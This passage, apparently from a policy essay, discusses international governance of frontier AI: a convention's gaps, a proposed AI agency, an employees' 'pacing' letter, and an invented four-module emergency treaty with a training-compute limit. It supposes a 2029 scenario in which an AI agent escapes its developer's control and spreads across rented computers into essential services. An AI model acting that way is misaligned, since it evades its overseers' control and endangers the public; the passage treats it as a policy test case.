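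The convention would help little in an AI emergency even if every signatory ratified it. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limits on training. It also does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Its members could use it as a forum, but they would need another agreement to control frontier models.

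Chesterman and Hall, who both took part in the work of the UN's AI Advisory Body, want the UN talks to lead to an international AI agency (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, 2026). The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and reporting incidents, help governments build regulatory capacity and provide a place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing countries, so that the United States and China could not hold up the process.

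Such a coalition could train staff and agree on testing methods, and the IAEA shows that an agency with little to do at first can become important later. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the coalition's agency would depend on their goodwill, as Britain's AISI does. Its early work would be useful mainly if the United States and China later joined.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives and wanted tools to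 slow AI if it became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter asks only for the means to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign it. That also made it easy for the companies to endorse. Their support would be more convincing if they let outsiders try out verification equipment in their data centres.

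### An outline with blanks

States could agree on the procedures of an emergency treaty now and set its numbers later. This invented outline has four modules, which states could accept separately.

| Module | Settle now | Leave blank | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Contact points, contents of a notice, deadline | Names of duty officers | Signature |
| Data centres | Contents of the register, choice of inspectors, protection of secrets | Smallest cluster covered | Ratification by the United States, China and three other states |
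| Emergency limit on training | How to count operations, who checks, a 90-day term | The limit and any exempt uses | A finding by a scientific panel, confirmed by Washington and Beijing |
| Lasting limits | Forum, voting rule, date of first review | The limits themselves | A later protocol |

The panel would need a narrow question to answer, because a broad one, such as whether AI had become "too dangerous", would produce a long argument. The text could direct the panel to determine whether an AI system had operated outside its developer's control for 72 hours and entered essential services in at least two countries.

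Suppose governments finish the text in 2027, and in 2029 an AI agent that meets this description spreads across rented computers. States that had accepted the first two modules would already be exchanging warnings and know where most large clusters were. The panel might have three days to make its finding, and the American and Chinese governments two more to confirm it. Officials would then use the register to propose a limit on new training. The limit could prevent companies from training a more capable version of the agent while engineers worked out what had gone wrong, though it would not stop the one already spreading.

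Countries would have to give their governments the necessary domestic powers when they ratified the emergency module. Otherwise, the 90 days might pass before legislatures voted on them.

### If interests change before anyone signs

Leicht's doubts about early agreements apply to this outline too. In 2026 a limit on training would probably have preserved the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. If a Chinese company moved ahead before 2029, Beijing might come to favor the limit and Washington might reject it. Having a draft ready can't make either country want an agreement, and the detailed inspection protocol for biological weapons achieved nothing in 2001 because the United States had turned against it.

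Distrust between the two governments already affects how they read each other's proposals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for cooperation with China on pacing AI while keeping American restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that it could still be useful for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries.

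Dividing a treaty into modules reduces the damage when governments' interests change. Governments that rejected the training limit could still accept the warnings or the register, and the rejected text would remain available if they changed their minds. But they might adopt the easy modules and then feel less pressure to accept the difficult ones.

The emergency module has the same weakness as the inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft. Either Washington or Beijing could refuse to confirm the panel's finding, and would have the strongest reason to do so if one of its own companies had caused the emergency. If the panel could activate the limit without their confirmation, both governments might refuse to ratify the module.

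### If the numbers go out of date

Suppose the drafters had instead written a limit of 10²⁵ operations into the treaty in 2027. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2029 could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The same limit would then allow much more capable models than the drafters had intended.

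The treaty could lower the limit by two-thirds each year to compensate. That would work if progress stayed close to its average, but a sudden advance could overtake it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at once. If progress slowed, the shrinking limit would eventually ban harmless models.

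Leaving the number blank avoids both errors but postpones the argument until the emergency, when a disagreement would do the most harm. The outline could include a fallback, such as half the computation of the largest registered training run, which would apply if governments had not agreed on a number within a week. A country that liked the fallback would have little reason to compromise, so governments would probably bargain over it before signing, almost as hard as over a permanent limit.
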